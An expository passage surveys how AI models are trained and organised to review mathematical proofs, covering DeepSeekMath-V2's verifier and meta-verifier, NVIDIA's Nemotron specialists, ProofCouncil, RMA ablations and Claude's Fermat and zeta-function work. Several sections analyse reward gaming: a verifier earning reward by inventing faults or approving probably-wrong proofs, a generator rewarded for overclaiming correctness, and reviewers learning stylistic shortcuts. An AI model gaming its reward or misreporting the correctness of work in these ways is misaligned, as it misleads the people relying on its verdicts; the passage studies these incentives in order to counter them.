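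### Training a reviewer on graded proofs

These experiments used questions with short answers, which a program can mark. A proof has to be read, so a model that learns to write proofs from rewards needs another model to grade them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained both models. The researchers note that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

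They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then graded a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The reviewer, which Shao and colleagues call the verifier, reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution, lists any faults and gives a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

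R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

multiplied by R_format, which is 1 if the review follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

A verifier can earn this reward by inventing an error. Suppose a proof relies on the false version of Lemma B, that 4 divides k(k + 1) for every integer k, and the experts gave the proof 0. A verifier could overlook the lemma, object to a sound step and also give the proof 0. It would earn the full reward, and training would make it more likely to invent other errors.

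To close the loophole, mathematicians also graded the verifier's reviews, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. A review gets 0 if all its complaints are wrong, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if they are all right and the review has no other mistakes. The verifier's reward becomes

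R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The verifier now gets no reward for the invented complaint, because R_meta is 0. With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and its scores remained as accurate. But the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reviews that this particular model rates highly.

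The meta-verifier does not look for faults that a review missed. It is instructed to treat a review that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only R_score penalises a missed fault, so the verifier is still biased towards approval. Suppose a verifier estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of containing a fatal error and a 40% chance of being correct, but has only an even chance of naming the real error if there is one. Approving the proof earns an average reward of 0.4, while reporting a fault earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The verifier therefore gets more reward for approving a proof that it rates as probably wrong.

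### Rewarding a prover for judging its own proof

The third model, the generator, writes proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and review it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained it to do both tasks. The verifier gives the proof a score s, which serves as the reward R_Y for the proof itself. The generator gives its own proof a score s′, and its self-review Z earns

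R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z).

The total reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

Suppose the generator has written the proof with the false Lemma B, and the verifier would give that proof a score of 0. The table compares what the generator can do next, assuming it follows the required layout and the verifier and meta-verifier judge correctly.

| What the generator does | R_Y | R_score | R_meta | Total reward |
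|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the proof is complete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports an imaginary fault and gives the proof 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the false lemma and gives the proof 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Corrects the lemma, then reports an imaginary fault and gives the proof 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Corrects the lemma and claims that the proof is complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for admitting an error than for claiming the proof is correct, and the highest reward for fixing it. This scoring doesn't favor deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting the error, because a correct proof scores at least 0.76 regardless of the self-review.

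These incentives depend on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier overlooks the false lemma and scores the proof 1, training discourages an accurate self-review. The generator receives a reward of 1.00 for claiming that the proof is complete, but only 0.76 for correctly reporting the false lemma and scoring its proof 0, because its self-assigned score then disagrees with the verifier's.

Shao and colleagues trained the models in several rounds. In each round they improved the verifier first, then used its parameters as the starting point for the generator. The next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. As the generator's proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new graded examples. The researchers eventually automated the grading:

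1. The verifier reviews each proof several times.
2. For every review that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several checks, and the review counts only if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reviews agree on the lowest score that any review gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. Researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

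In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. The paper reports good agreement with experts in quality checks but gives no figures. However, if the verifier consistently misses a certain kind of error, proofs containing it enter the next round of training labeled as correct.

### Do the proofs get better?

Shao and colleagues tested self-correction on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 independent threads per problem. In each thread, the generator wrote a proof and reviewed it, then tried again with both the proof and the review as input. The thread ended when the generator gave its own proof full marks or reached the attempt limit, which the researchers varied from one to eight.

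The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased, although the paper shows the gains only in a graph. For each problem, the proof that the generator scored highest also did better than the average proof, so its self-reviews helped it choose.

The scores came from a majority vote of 32 reviews by the final verifier. The generator had learned to write proofs that a verifier of this kind would approve, so the gains show that revision made the proofs more acceptable to that verifier, but not how many more were correct. The experiment also did not compare revision with writing fresh proofs using the same amount of computing, or test a generator trained without the reward for self-review.

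Human experts graded the system's contest results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For these results, it started with 64 proofs per problem, reviewed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect both the training and a large search.

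### Training without the reward for self-review

NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 Olympiad used a similar method but dropped the reward for self-review. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two specialists from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model.

The first specialist learned by imitating examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which included proofs for nearly 16,000 contest problems, revisions, reviews of proofs and checks of those reviews. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron on 414,890 of these examples, 57% of which were reviews of proofs. The second specialist learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original model solved in some attempts but not all. The researchers largely followed Shao and colleagues' reward design, but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-review a weight of 0.

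Each model worked separately on 30 difficult problems, worth 210 points in total. It wrote, reviewed and revised its own proofs for up to eight rounds. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the results.

| Model | Points from accepted proofs after one round | Points after eight rounds, including the best unaccepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 70 | 165 |
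| Trained by reinforcement learning | 47 | 180 |

The fine-tuned model did much better than the original at first, but the original did almost as well once it had eight rounds to revise its proofs. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept a clearer lead over the original. This suggests that training can help without a reward for self-review, but there was no matching model trained with that reward, so the effect of omitting the reward is unknown. These totals also don't separate the effect of better proofs from the effect of better reviews.

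### Better reviewers or only stricter ones?

Moshkov and colleagues also tested the models as reviewers on 300 proofs, using the jury's grades as the standard. Each model reviewed every proof eight times. In the last two rows, the two specialists form a panel with 16 reviews per proof.

| Reviewer | Approvals required | Faulty proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
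| Trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Both specialists accepted far fewer faulty proofs than the original model, but they also rejected most of the correct ones. When the panel needed only 12 approvals to accept a proof, its error rates came close to the original model's. The specialists may therefore have become stricter without becoming much better at telling correct proofs from faulty ones. The evidence is limited, because the confidence intervals are wide and the researchers chose the proofs partly by the specialists' scores, which may have made the test harder for the specialists.

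Strictness suited this system because accepting a faulty proof ended the search for a solution to that problem, while a correct proof that the panel rejected usually stayed among the candidates for revision. Training two specialists also made their errors less alike. The model fine-tuned on examples accepted eight faulty proofs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning rejected six of them. The original model would have rejected only two if it had been the second reviewer instead.

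*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* tests more directly whether a trained reviewer understands the mathematics better. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to reproduce human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs. The reward depended only on whether the model's verdict matched the human one, not on its reasons.

They then tested it on 204 proofs from harder competitions, taking the majority verdict of five reviews. Before training, only 23% of the proofs it accepted were correct. After training, 54% were, and it still accepted 95% of the correct proofs. However, the untrained model did about as well with a stricter prompt. With that prompt, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, though its acceptance rate for correct proofs fell to 87%. Training made the choice of prompt matter much less.

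The researchers also collected solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer and half had a wrong one. After training, the reviewer accepted far fewer solutions, including only 17% of those with right answers, down from 67%. Yet 37% of the solutions it accepted had wrong answers, compared with 40% before training, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of its rejections may have been fair, because a right answer can come from bad reasoning, but accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. The researchers suspect the reviewer had learned to spot stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, more than mathematical errors.

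Kong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training can improve a reviewer's judgement. For AdvancedMathBench, they trained a reviewer in stages, starting from a small open-weight model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested each version on 94 proofs held out from training.

| Version of the reviewer | Faulty proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 23.9% |
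| Reward for the right verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Reward for the right verdict and sound reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| The same, with more expert-graded proofs, mostly faulty | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| The same, with about 1,200 correct proofs added | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| The same, with eight reviews that must all approve | 15.0% | 20.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the model stricter, and adding more faulty proofs to the training data made it stricter still. Once the data also contained enough correct proofs, the model accepted fewer faulty proofs and rejected fewer correct ones than before training, which strictness alone could not achieve. Training lowered the false-acceptance rate by about 25 percentage points, and requiring eight approvals lowered it by another 8 points. These amounts might have differed if the researchers had made the changes in another order.

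GPT-5.5 accepted 20% of the faulty proofs in the same set and rejected 36.8% of the correct ones. However, Kong and colleagues held out particular proofs but do not say that they held out the problems, so their reviewer may have had the advantage of training on experts' criticisms of other attempts at the same problem. With only 94 proofs, the difference between the two kinds of reward may also be due to a few verdicts.

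### What training can teach by mistake

A reviewer trained with rewards for matching human verdicts may learn to rely on clues unrelated to the mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers* demonstrates this with a simple rule, applied to the test proofs that accompany its training data. The rule rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", accepts any other proof that contains a line of three hyphens, and rejects the rest. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models wrote better proofs than the others and often separated sections with hyphens.

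For each problem in the test with whole-number answers, each model contributes equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so recognizing a model's style does not help a reviewer tell them apart. A balanced test can reveal that a reviewer relies on style, but it does not prevent the reviewer from learning to do so.

Rewarding reviewers for sound reasons makes shortcuts less effective, since a reviewer cannot identify the real fault by counting hyphens. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier checks only the faults that a review reports. Kong and colleagues instead have a model compare each review with an expert's analysis of the same proof, so they can penalise a review for missing the decisive error as well as for inventing one. The comparison model agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. This method needs an expert analysis of every training proof, and Kong and colleagues had about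 2,000.

The balance of the training data also affects how strict a reviewer is. Most proofs of hard problems are wrong, so a reviewer can earn a good reward by rejecting nearly everything. To prevent this, Moshkov and colleagues discarded some of the reviews that gave a proof 0. Kong and colleagues had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the repaired versions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approved to the training data. On the main benchmark, both models accepted more than a quarter of the faulty proofs, so some of the added proofs may still contain errors.

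The people who graded the proofs for the Qwen experiment also made mistakes. The project that collected their verdicts estimated that about 90% were correct. Without training on these verdicts, gpt-oss-120b already matched them on about 88% of the test proofs, so the researchers saw little point in using the data to train a model that strong.

Models that learn from other models' reviews may miss the same errors, and repeating the reviews will not reveal them. In the Nemotron tests, one proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument. The original model and both specialists each reviewed it eight times, and all 24 reviews gave it full marks. The jury gave it 0, and a counterexample shows that the proof's claimed optimum is wrong.

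At the 2026 Olympiad, the official human graders gave the Nemotron system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system's own reviewers had estimated about 32 points, and the jury gave about the same score when it graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit to the solutions to Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the human graders. The three jury models come from different companies, so one company's training method cannot explain all the grading errors they shared with Nemotron's reviewers.

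A reviewer stronger than the prover can also miss serious errors. In another test in *Scaling Generative Verifiers*, GPT-5 reviewed 48 proofs that the weaker gpt-oss-120b had written for two very hard problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving it a reference solution or taking a majority of five reviews did not fix this.

### From olympiad problems to research lemmas

None of these experiments tests whether a reviewer trained on contest problems gets better at judging research lemmas. Kong and colleagues come closest, testing their reviewer on proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, but they trained it on the same kind of problem. In the Qwen experiment, the trained model did better on harder proofs but not on problems with whole-number answers, which suggests that improvements may not carry over even within competition mathematics.

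One obstacle is that contest solutions and research papers follow different rules for citing results. Shao and colleagues instruct their verifier to withhold full marks from any solution that cites a result from a paper without proving it. That makes sense for an olympiad problem, which has a self-contained solution. A reviewer that applied the same rule to the Fermat project would fault every informal proof that cites Ribet's theorem. Researchers can rewrite the instruction, but they would then have to test whether the reviewer can judge if a cited theorem applies, a skill its training never required.

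A reviewer trained on contest problems also seldom learns to doubt the statement being proved. When an olympiad problem asks for a proof, the organisers have already checked that the statement is true, so any fault must be in the solution. The false lemmas in the Fermat run had faults in their statements, such as a missing assumption that two maps respect addition. Li and colleagues trained models to disprove false statements, which is closer to what those reviewers had to do. But most of the training examples were made by deleting a hypothesis from a known theorem, and an agent can get a new lemma wrong in many other ways.

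## How much comes from instructions and from the way agents are organised?

Researchers can find out how much instructions and organisation contribute by changing them while keeping the model fixed. Huang and Yang did this in 2025 with three existing models. They wrote new instructions and called each model in a loop, and reported that all three could then prove five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

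### Six steps with one model

The same model carries out every step of the pipeline:

1. It writes a solution. The instructions put rigour above reaching an answer, and tell the model to present a partial result it can prove instead of guessing.
2. It rereads the solution and tries to improve it.
3. It reviews the solution step by step and lists every fault, quoting the passage where each occurs.
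4. In an optional step, it rereads the list and deletes any mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution using the list, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five reviews, and gives up on one that keeps failing.

Step 2 helps partly because it gives the model more tokens for reasoning. Each call to Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens, and the model almost always used them all on the first draft.

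In step 3, the instructions tell the model to act as a "verifier", not a solver, and forbid it to correct errors or fill gaps. Huang and Yang don't explain this rule, but it might keep the model from overlooking gaps it can fill itself. Suppose a proof supports Lemma B, that k(k + 1) is always even, only by trying k = 1, 2 and 3. A reviewer that knows the general argument could supply it while reading and pass the proof. Under the rule, it has to report that the argument is missing. Huang and Yang did not run the pipeline without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

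They compared their results with those of MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best one, which people then graded.

| Model | Best of 32 attempts | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Five out of six is 83.3%, although the paper gives 85.7%. The two columns also measure slightly different things. MathArena's percentages are not multiples of one sixth, so they must include partial credit or averages over several runs. For the pipeline, Huang and Yang offer the published proofs as evidence. They ran it "some number of times" on each problem, so the comparison also does not control for the amount of computing used.

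The pipeline also improved results in an independent test. MathArena ran its public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants, compared with 57.7% and 92nd place for Gemini alone. Some of this gain may come from extra computing, because the pipeline makes many calls to the model for each problem.

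All three models failed on the Olympiad's last problem, which is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. This fails on a 3 × 3 grid. If the uncovered squares are in column 3 of the first row and column 1 of the second, one tile can cover column 2 in both rows, to the left of one uncovered square and to the right of the other. Huang and Yang instructed the reviewer to check every step but did not suggest trying small cases like this, and they had switched off the tools for running code.

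The pipeline's scores cannot separate the effect of its instructions from the effect of its organisation. In experiments that changed only the wording of instructions, a stricter prompt made an untrained Qwen reviewer about as selective as one trained on human verdicts, but an instruction to acknowledge criticism made a team of agents solve fewer problems.

### A reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts

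Organisation also determines what information a reviewer retains. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which an author agent revises a proof and a critic agent reviews each version. Both run on GPT-5.5 Pro. The author agent can also query a "council" of three models for ideas, or send a calculation to an agent with computer algebra software.

The critic normally keeps its conversation from one round to the next so it can follow up on earlier complaints, but it may get used to an argument it has discussed several times. The harness therefore starts a new conversation for the critic every three rounds. If a critic with a history accepts the proof, a fresh critic must accept it too before the harness treats the problem as solved.

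ProofCouncil took part in the second First Proof challenge. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers themselves ran four systems on ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished. At least two experts refereed each system's solution without knowing which system had written it. ProofCouncil did best, with solutions to six of the ten problems that needed at most minor revisions.

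ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one of the ten problems because of technical errors. It solved six of the other nine, while a single query to its main model, GPT-5.5 Pro, solved four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single query. With only nine problems, the difference could be luck. Any real gain may also come partly from the council's other models, which contributed ideas.

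On Problem 10, one of the unsolved problems, critics with a history accepted seven drafts of a solution, and fresh critics rejected all seven. The referees later found that the submitted solution needed major revisions, so the fresh critics seem to have been right. Both kinds of critic used the same model and nearly the same instructions. The instructions for later rounds even required the critic to reread the whole proof and not to assume that the author had dealt with earlier concerns.

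The fresh critics had not seen the earlier conversation or the author's message about the new draft. Either could have made the other critics too lenient. But the seven drafts were versions of one proof, and any second review will catch some errors that the first missed. To isolate the effect of memory, Schmitt and colleagues would have to send the same drafts to a second critic that also had a conversation history.

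A fresh critic did not prevent every mistake. On Problem 8, the harness accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the proof's references did not support, although the critic had been instructed to check cited results online. Abouzaid and colleagues found many citation failures even in systems that tried to check citations. They also noticed that solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

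When Schmitt and colleagues later showed the Problem 8 submission to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was and recommended only minor revisions. It changed its recommendation to major revisions after seeing the human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports. On Problem 3 the critic was too strict, rejecting every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor points.

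ProofCouncil also worked on 30 open problems from researchers, 21 of whom had sent feedback by the time of the paper. None reported that a claimed solution was mathematically false, but two found that it had solved an easier version of their problem. The author agent had been instructed not to "silently solve a different problem", and the critic agent was supposed to check the interpretation. Schmitt and colleagues explain that the critic shares the author agent's reading of the problem, so it is unlikely to notice such a mistake.

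### Removing one part at a time

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, tested the parts of a reviewing procedure separately. Their harness, Research Math Agents, uses four checks to look for faults. They are easiest to describe with a faulty proof of the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n:

- A gap critic, which is a model, looks for steps that do not follow.
- A structural checker, which is a program, traces which claims rely on which. It would notice if Lemma B had no proof.
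- A completeness judge, also a model, asks whether the proof as a whole establishes the theorem.
- A fidelity analysis asks whether the proof addresses the intended problem. It would object if the proof covered only odd primes.

The harness deals with the most serious faults first. If two are equally serious, it starts with the one that affects more of the proof. In the triangle example, a fault in L2 would come before an equally serious one in A, because three statements depend on L2 and only one depends on A.

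Zhao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for most of their experiments. They first compared the full harness with a plain loop in which a single call rereads the proof and either revises it or declares that it has no issues. Both had the same tools and a budget of $1,850 for the ten problems from the second First Proof challenge. Mathematicians who did not know which system had written each proof judged that the full harness solved eight problems and the plain loop four.

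This comparison rules out a larger budget as the explanation, but it has only ten problems. Even if the harness solved all four problems that the plain loop solved, the problems that only one method solved would split four to none, and two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight. The verdicts also depend somewhat on the judges. The panel that Zhao and colleagues recruited passed seven of ProofCouncil's solutions, while the official referees passed six.

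They then weakened one part of the harness at a time and ran each version on 30 other research problems, with a limit of $100 per problem. Three models scored the proofs from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or 8 means the proof is essentially correct, and 3 or 4 means a crucial lemma or case is missing.

| Change to the harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| No fidelity analysis | 6.4 |
| No gap critic | 6.1 |
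| No completeness judge | 5.8 |
| No structural checker | 5.4 |
| Faults repaired in the order found | 5.4 |
| Whole research record given to every agent | 3.4 |
| No memory between rounds | 2.6 |

Removing any one of the four checks lowered the score by 2 to 3 points, while removing the harness's memory lowered it by almost 6. A reviewer's report is of little use if the agent that should act on it cannot see it in the next round. But the table does not show that memory matters more than review, because no version removed reviewing altogether. Each version without a check still had the other three, which could find many of the same faults.

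Zhao and colleagues ran most versions only once and do not rank those with similar scores. One of the three judges was Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the proofs. Giving each agent the whole record also caused calls to fail, so distraction by irrelevant material does not fully explain that version's low score.

Mathematicians confirmed the importance of memory in a separate test, which compared two versions of the harness with the same model, prompts, tools and budget. The version that stored individual records of faults, attempts and results solved 25 of the 30 problems, while the version that stored a summary solved 16. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

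The whole harness also did much better than its model alone in two other tests. The organisers of SOOHAK, a private set of 40 hard problems, ran Claude Opus 4.8 three times with the harness and three times without. Its average success rate was 42.5% with the harness and 12.5% without. In the other test, Lean, whose verdicts do not depend on a grader's judgement, accepted proofs of 213 of 300 formal statements with the harness and 121 without. Neither test gave the model alone the same amount of computing as the harness.

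### Replacing the separate reviewer

None of these experiments removed only the separate reviewer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues did so with a harness called Ansatz in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Normally, several worker agents propose results and a fresh verifier decides which ones enter a shared graph of facts. In one version, the workers reviewed their own results instead.

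The full system passed all ten problems from the second First Proof challenge by the researchers' own criterion, which counted one partial result as a pass. The version with self-review passed six, and three other versions, each with a different part removed, passed between six and eight. Models did most of the grading for all of these versions, so the ten passes are not comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

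The full system passed ten problems and the version with self-review passed six, but two problems account for half of that difference. No reduced version passed either one, and the full system used 65% of its tokens on them, so persistence may explain those two results better than the separate verifier does. Of the other eight problems, the full system passed all eight and the version with self-review passed six. The self-review version had initially marked one of the two it failed as solved, but a later review rejected the result.

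The workers' reviews were very lenient, rejecting 3 of 831 submissions (about 0.4%). A fresh verifier reexamined 206 results that the workers had accepted and rejected 20 of them (about 10%). Jiang and colleagues did not choose the 206 entirely at random, and no expert checked the fresh verifier's judgments, so 10% is not an estimate of the share of false results. Still, a self-review that approves nearly everything provides little protection, even if many submissions are correct.

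Results from different finished systems are harder to interpret, because their models differ as well. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third challenge, in October 2026, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and Siege three. Jiang and colleagues describe Siege as a workflow that uses Claude Opus 5.5. A strong model in a harness can evidently do worse than another strong model, but these scores do not show how much either harness added.

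### Before and after Prove2Me

The Fermat project offers a comparison on a much larger scale, though not a controlled one. Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts to formalise the theorem began with some success, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me. Anthropic credits the platform with three improvements:

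- A shared graph of statements helped agents decide what to prove next. It also reduced the harm when agents lost earlier information from their contexts, and let more of them work in parallel.
- Separate files for statements and proofs made Lean's checks faster and cheaper.
- A description of each statement in ordinary language let agents search for earlier results and reuse them.

According to Chen and colleagues, the second change matters because agents in an ordinary Lean project might all fill in missing proofs in the same set of files. When one agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents editing the same file interfere with one another. Prove2Me avoids both problems by using separate cards.

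Other things may have changed too. The successful run built on the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. It also used a multi-agent harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether the earlier attempts used the same harness or model, how many agents took part, or how much computing power they had. The researchers could also learn from the failures before trying again.

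The before-and-after account therefore supports the claim that organisation helped, but does not show how much. It agrees with the memory experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which did keep the model and the budget the same. Neither the failures nor the three improvements are specifically about reviewing, but a shared graph still makes correction easier, because a reviewer can examine one exact statement and other agents can see the result.

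Repeating the whole Fermat project with and without the platform would be expensive, but a smaller theorem would be enough for the comparison. Agents on three personal Claude subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. For a project like this, researchers could give two teams the same model and budget and let only one use the shared graph.

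### What the Fermat reviewers were told

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its timeline of the run includes the reviewers' instructions, so it is unclear whether the harness required agents to check statements before proving them, a person suggested it, or the agents started doing it on their own.

The false acceptance on Day 11, when a reviewer argued about a case instead of computing it, is also hard to interpret without the instructions. The reviewer may have ignored an instruction to compute cases, and repeating it might not help much. But if the instructions did not mention computing, a sentence telling reviewers to do so might have prevented the mistake.

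A harness can sometimes enforce a rule without relying on the reviewer to follow it. For example, when people audit the main statements of a Prove2Me project, the platform gives an auditor agent the Lean code and its definitions, but not the original text. The agent translates the code back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original.

The auditor has never seen the source, so it cannot read the author's intention into the code. In a translation that Chen and colleagues show for one of Erdős's problems, GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that the statement required only n < M. This allows n = 0, though a reader might have expected n to be at least 3. A reviewer that has seen the source may overlook such a difference even when instructed to read the code literally.

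### Checking with little human direction

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When the employee asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs. The employee's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

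Claude did not prove the hypothesis in these sessions, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places them all, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

Two of the subagents developed the main ideas, with contributions from 13 others, and 30 more looked for new ideas without success. Another 13, more than a fifth of the total, served mainly as validators, checking the arguments. The last two helped write the paper. Subagents also ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then examined the work, and Claude helped an employee produce a Lean proof.

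The person who started the session apparently did not design this review process. In a Google DeepMind study of about 100 agents, some also audited other agents' work and reported invalid solutions without being specifically asked to. These cases suggest that training has made the models inclined to check mathematical work. They could have learned this from the many texts in which mathematicians test and criticise proofs, or from later training that rewards correct answers.

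Agents that get little direction from a person can still have many instructions. In the zeta-function sessions, the coordinating agent had to give the subagents their tasks, so the validators may simply have done what another copy of Claude told them to. Claude Code also gives its model standing instructions, which Anthropic's announcement does not quote. If these encouraged the model to test its work or ask other agents to review it, they could explain some of the checking.

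Agents may also check their work because of the task itself, even if the prompt does not mention checking. Someone who asks for a proof of a famous conjecture wants a correct one, and an agent with a program that can test thousands of zeros has an obvious use for it. Anthropic reported these sessions because they produced a notable result. It would have been less likely to report sessions in which the agents checked nothing and announced a false proof, so successful examples cannot show how often models start checking by themselves.

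To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same model the same problems in two versions of a harness, one that asks for reviews and one that never mentions them. They would need to publish everything the agents read, including the standing instructions and the messages between agents. The second version would show how much the model checks proofs without being asked. To find out how much of that checking comes from a particular stage of training, they would also have to run an earlier version of the model under the same conditions.
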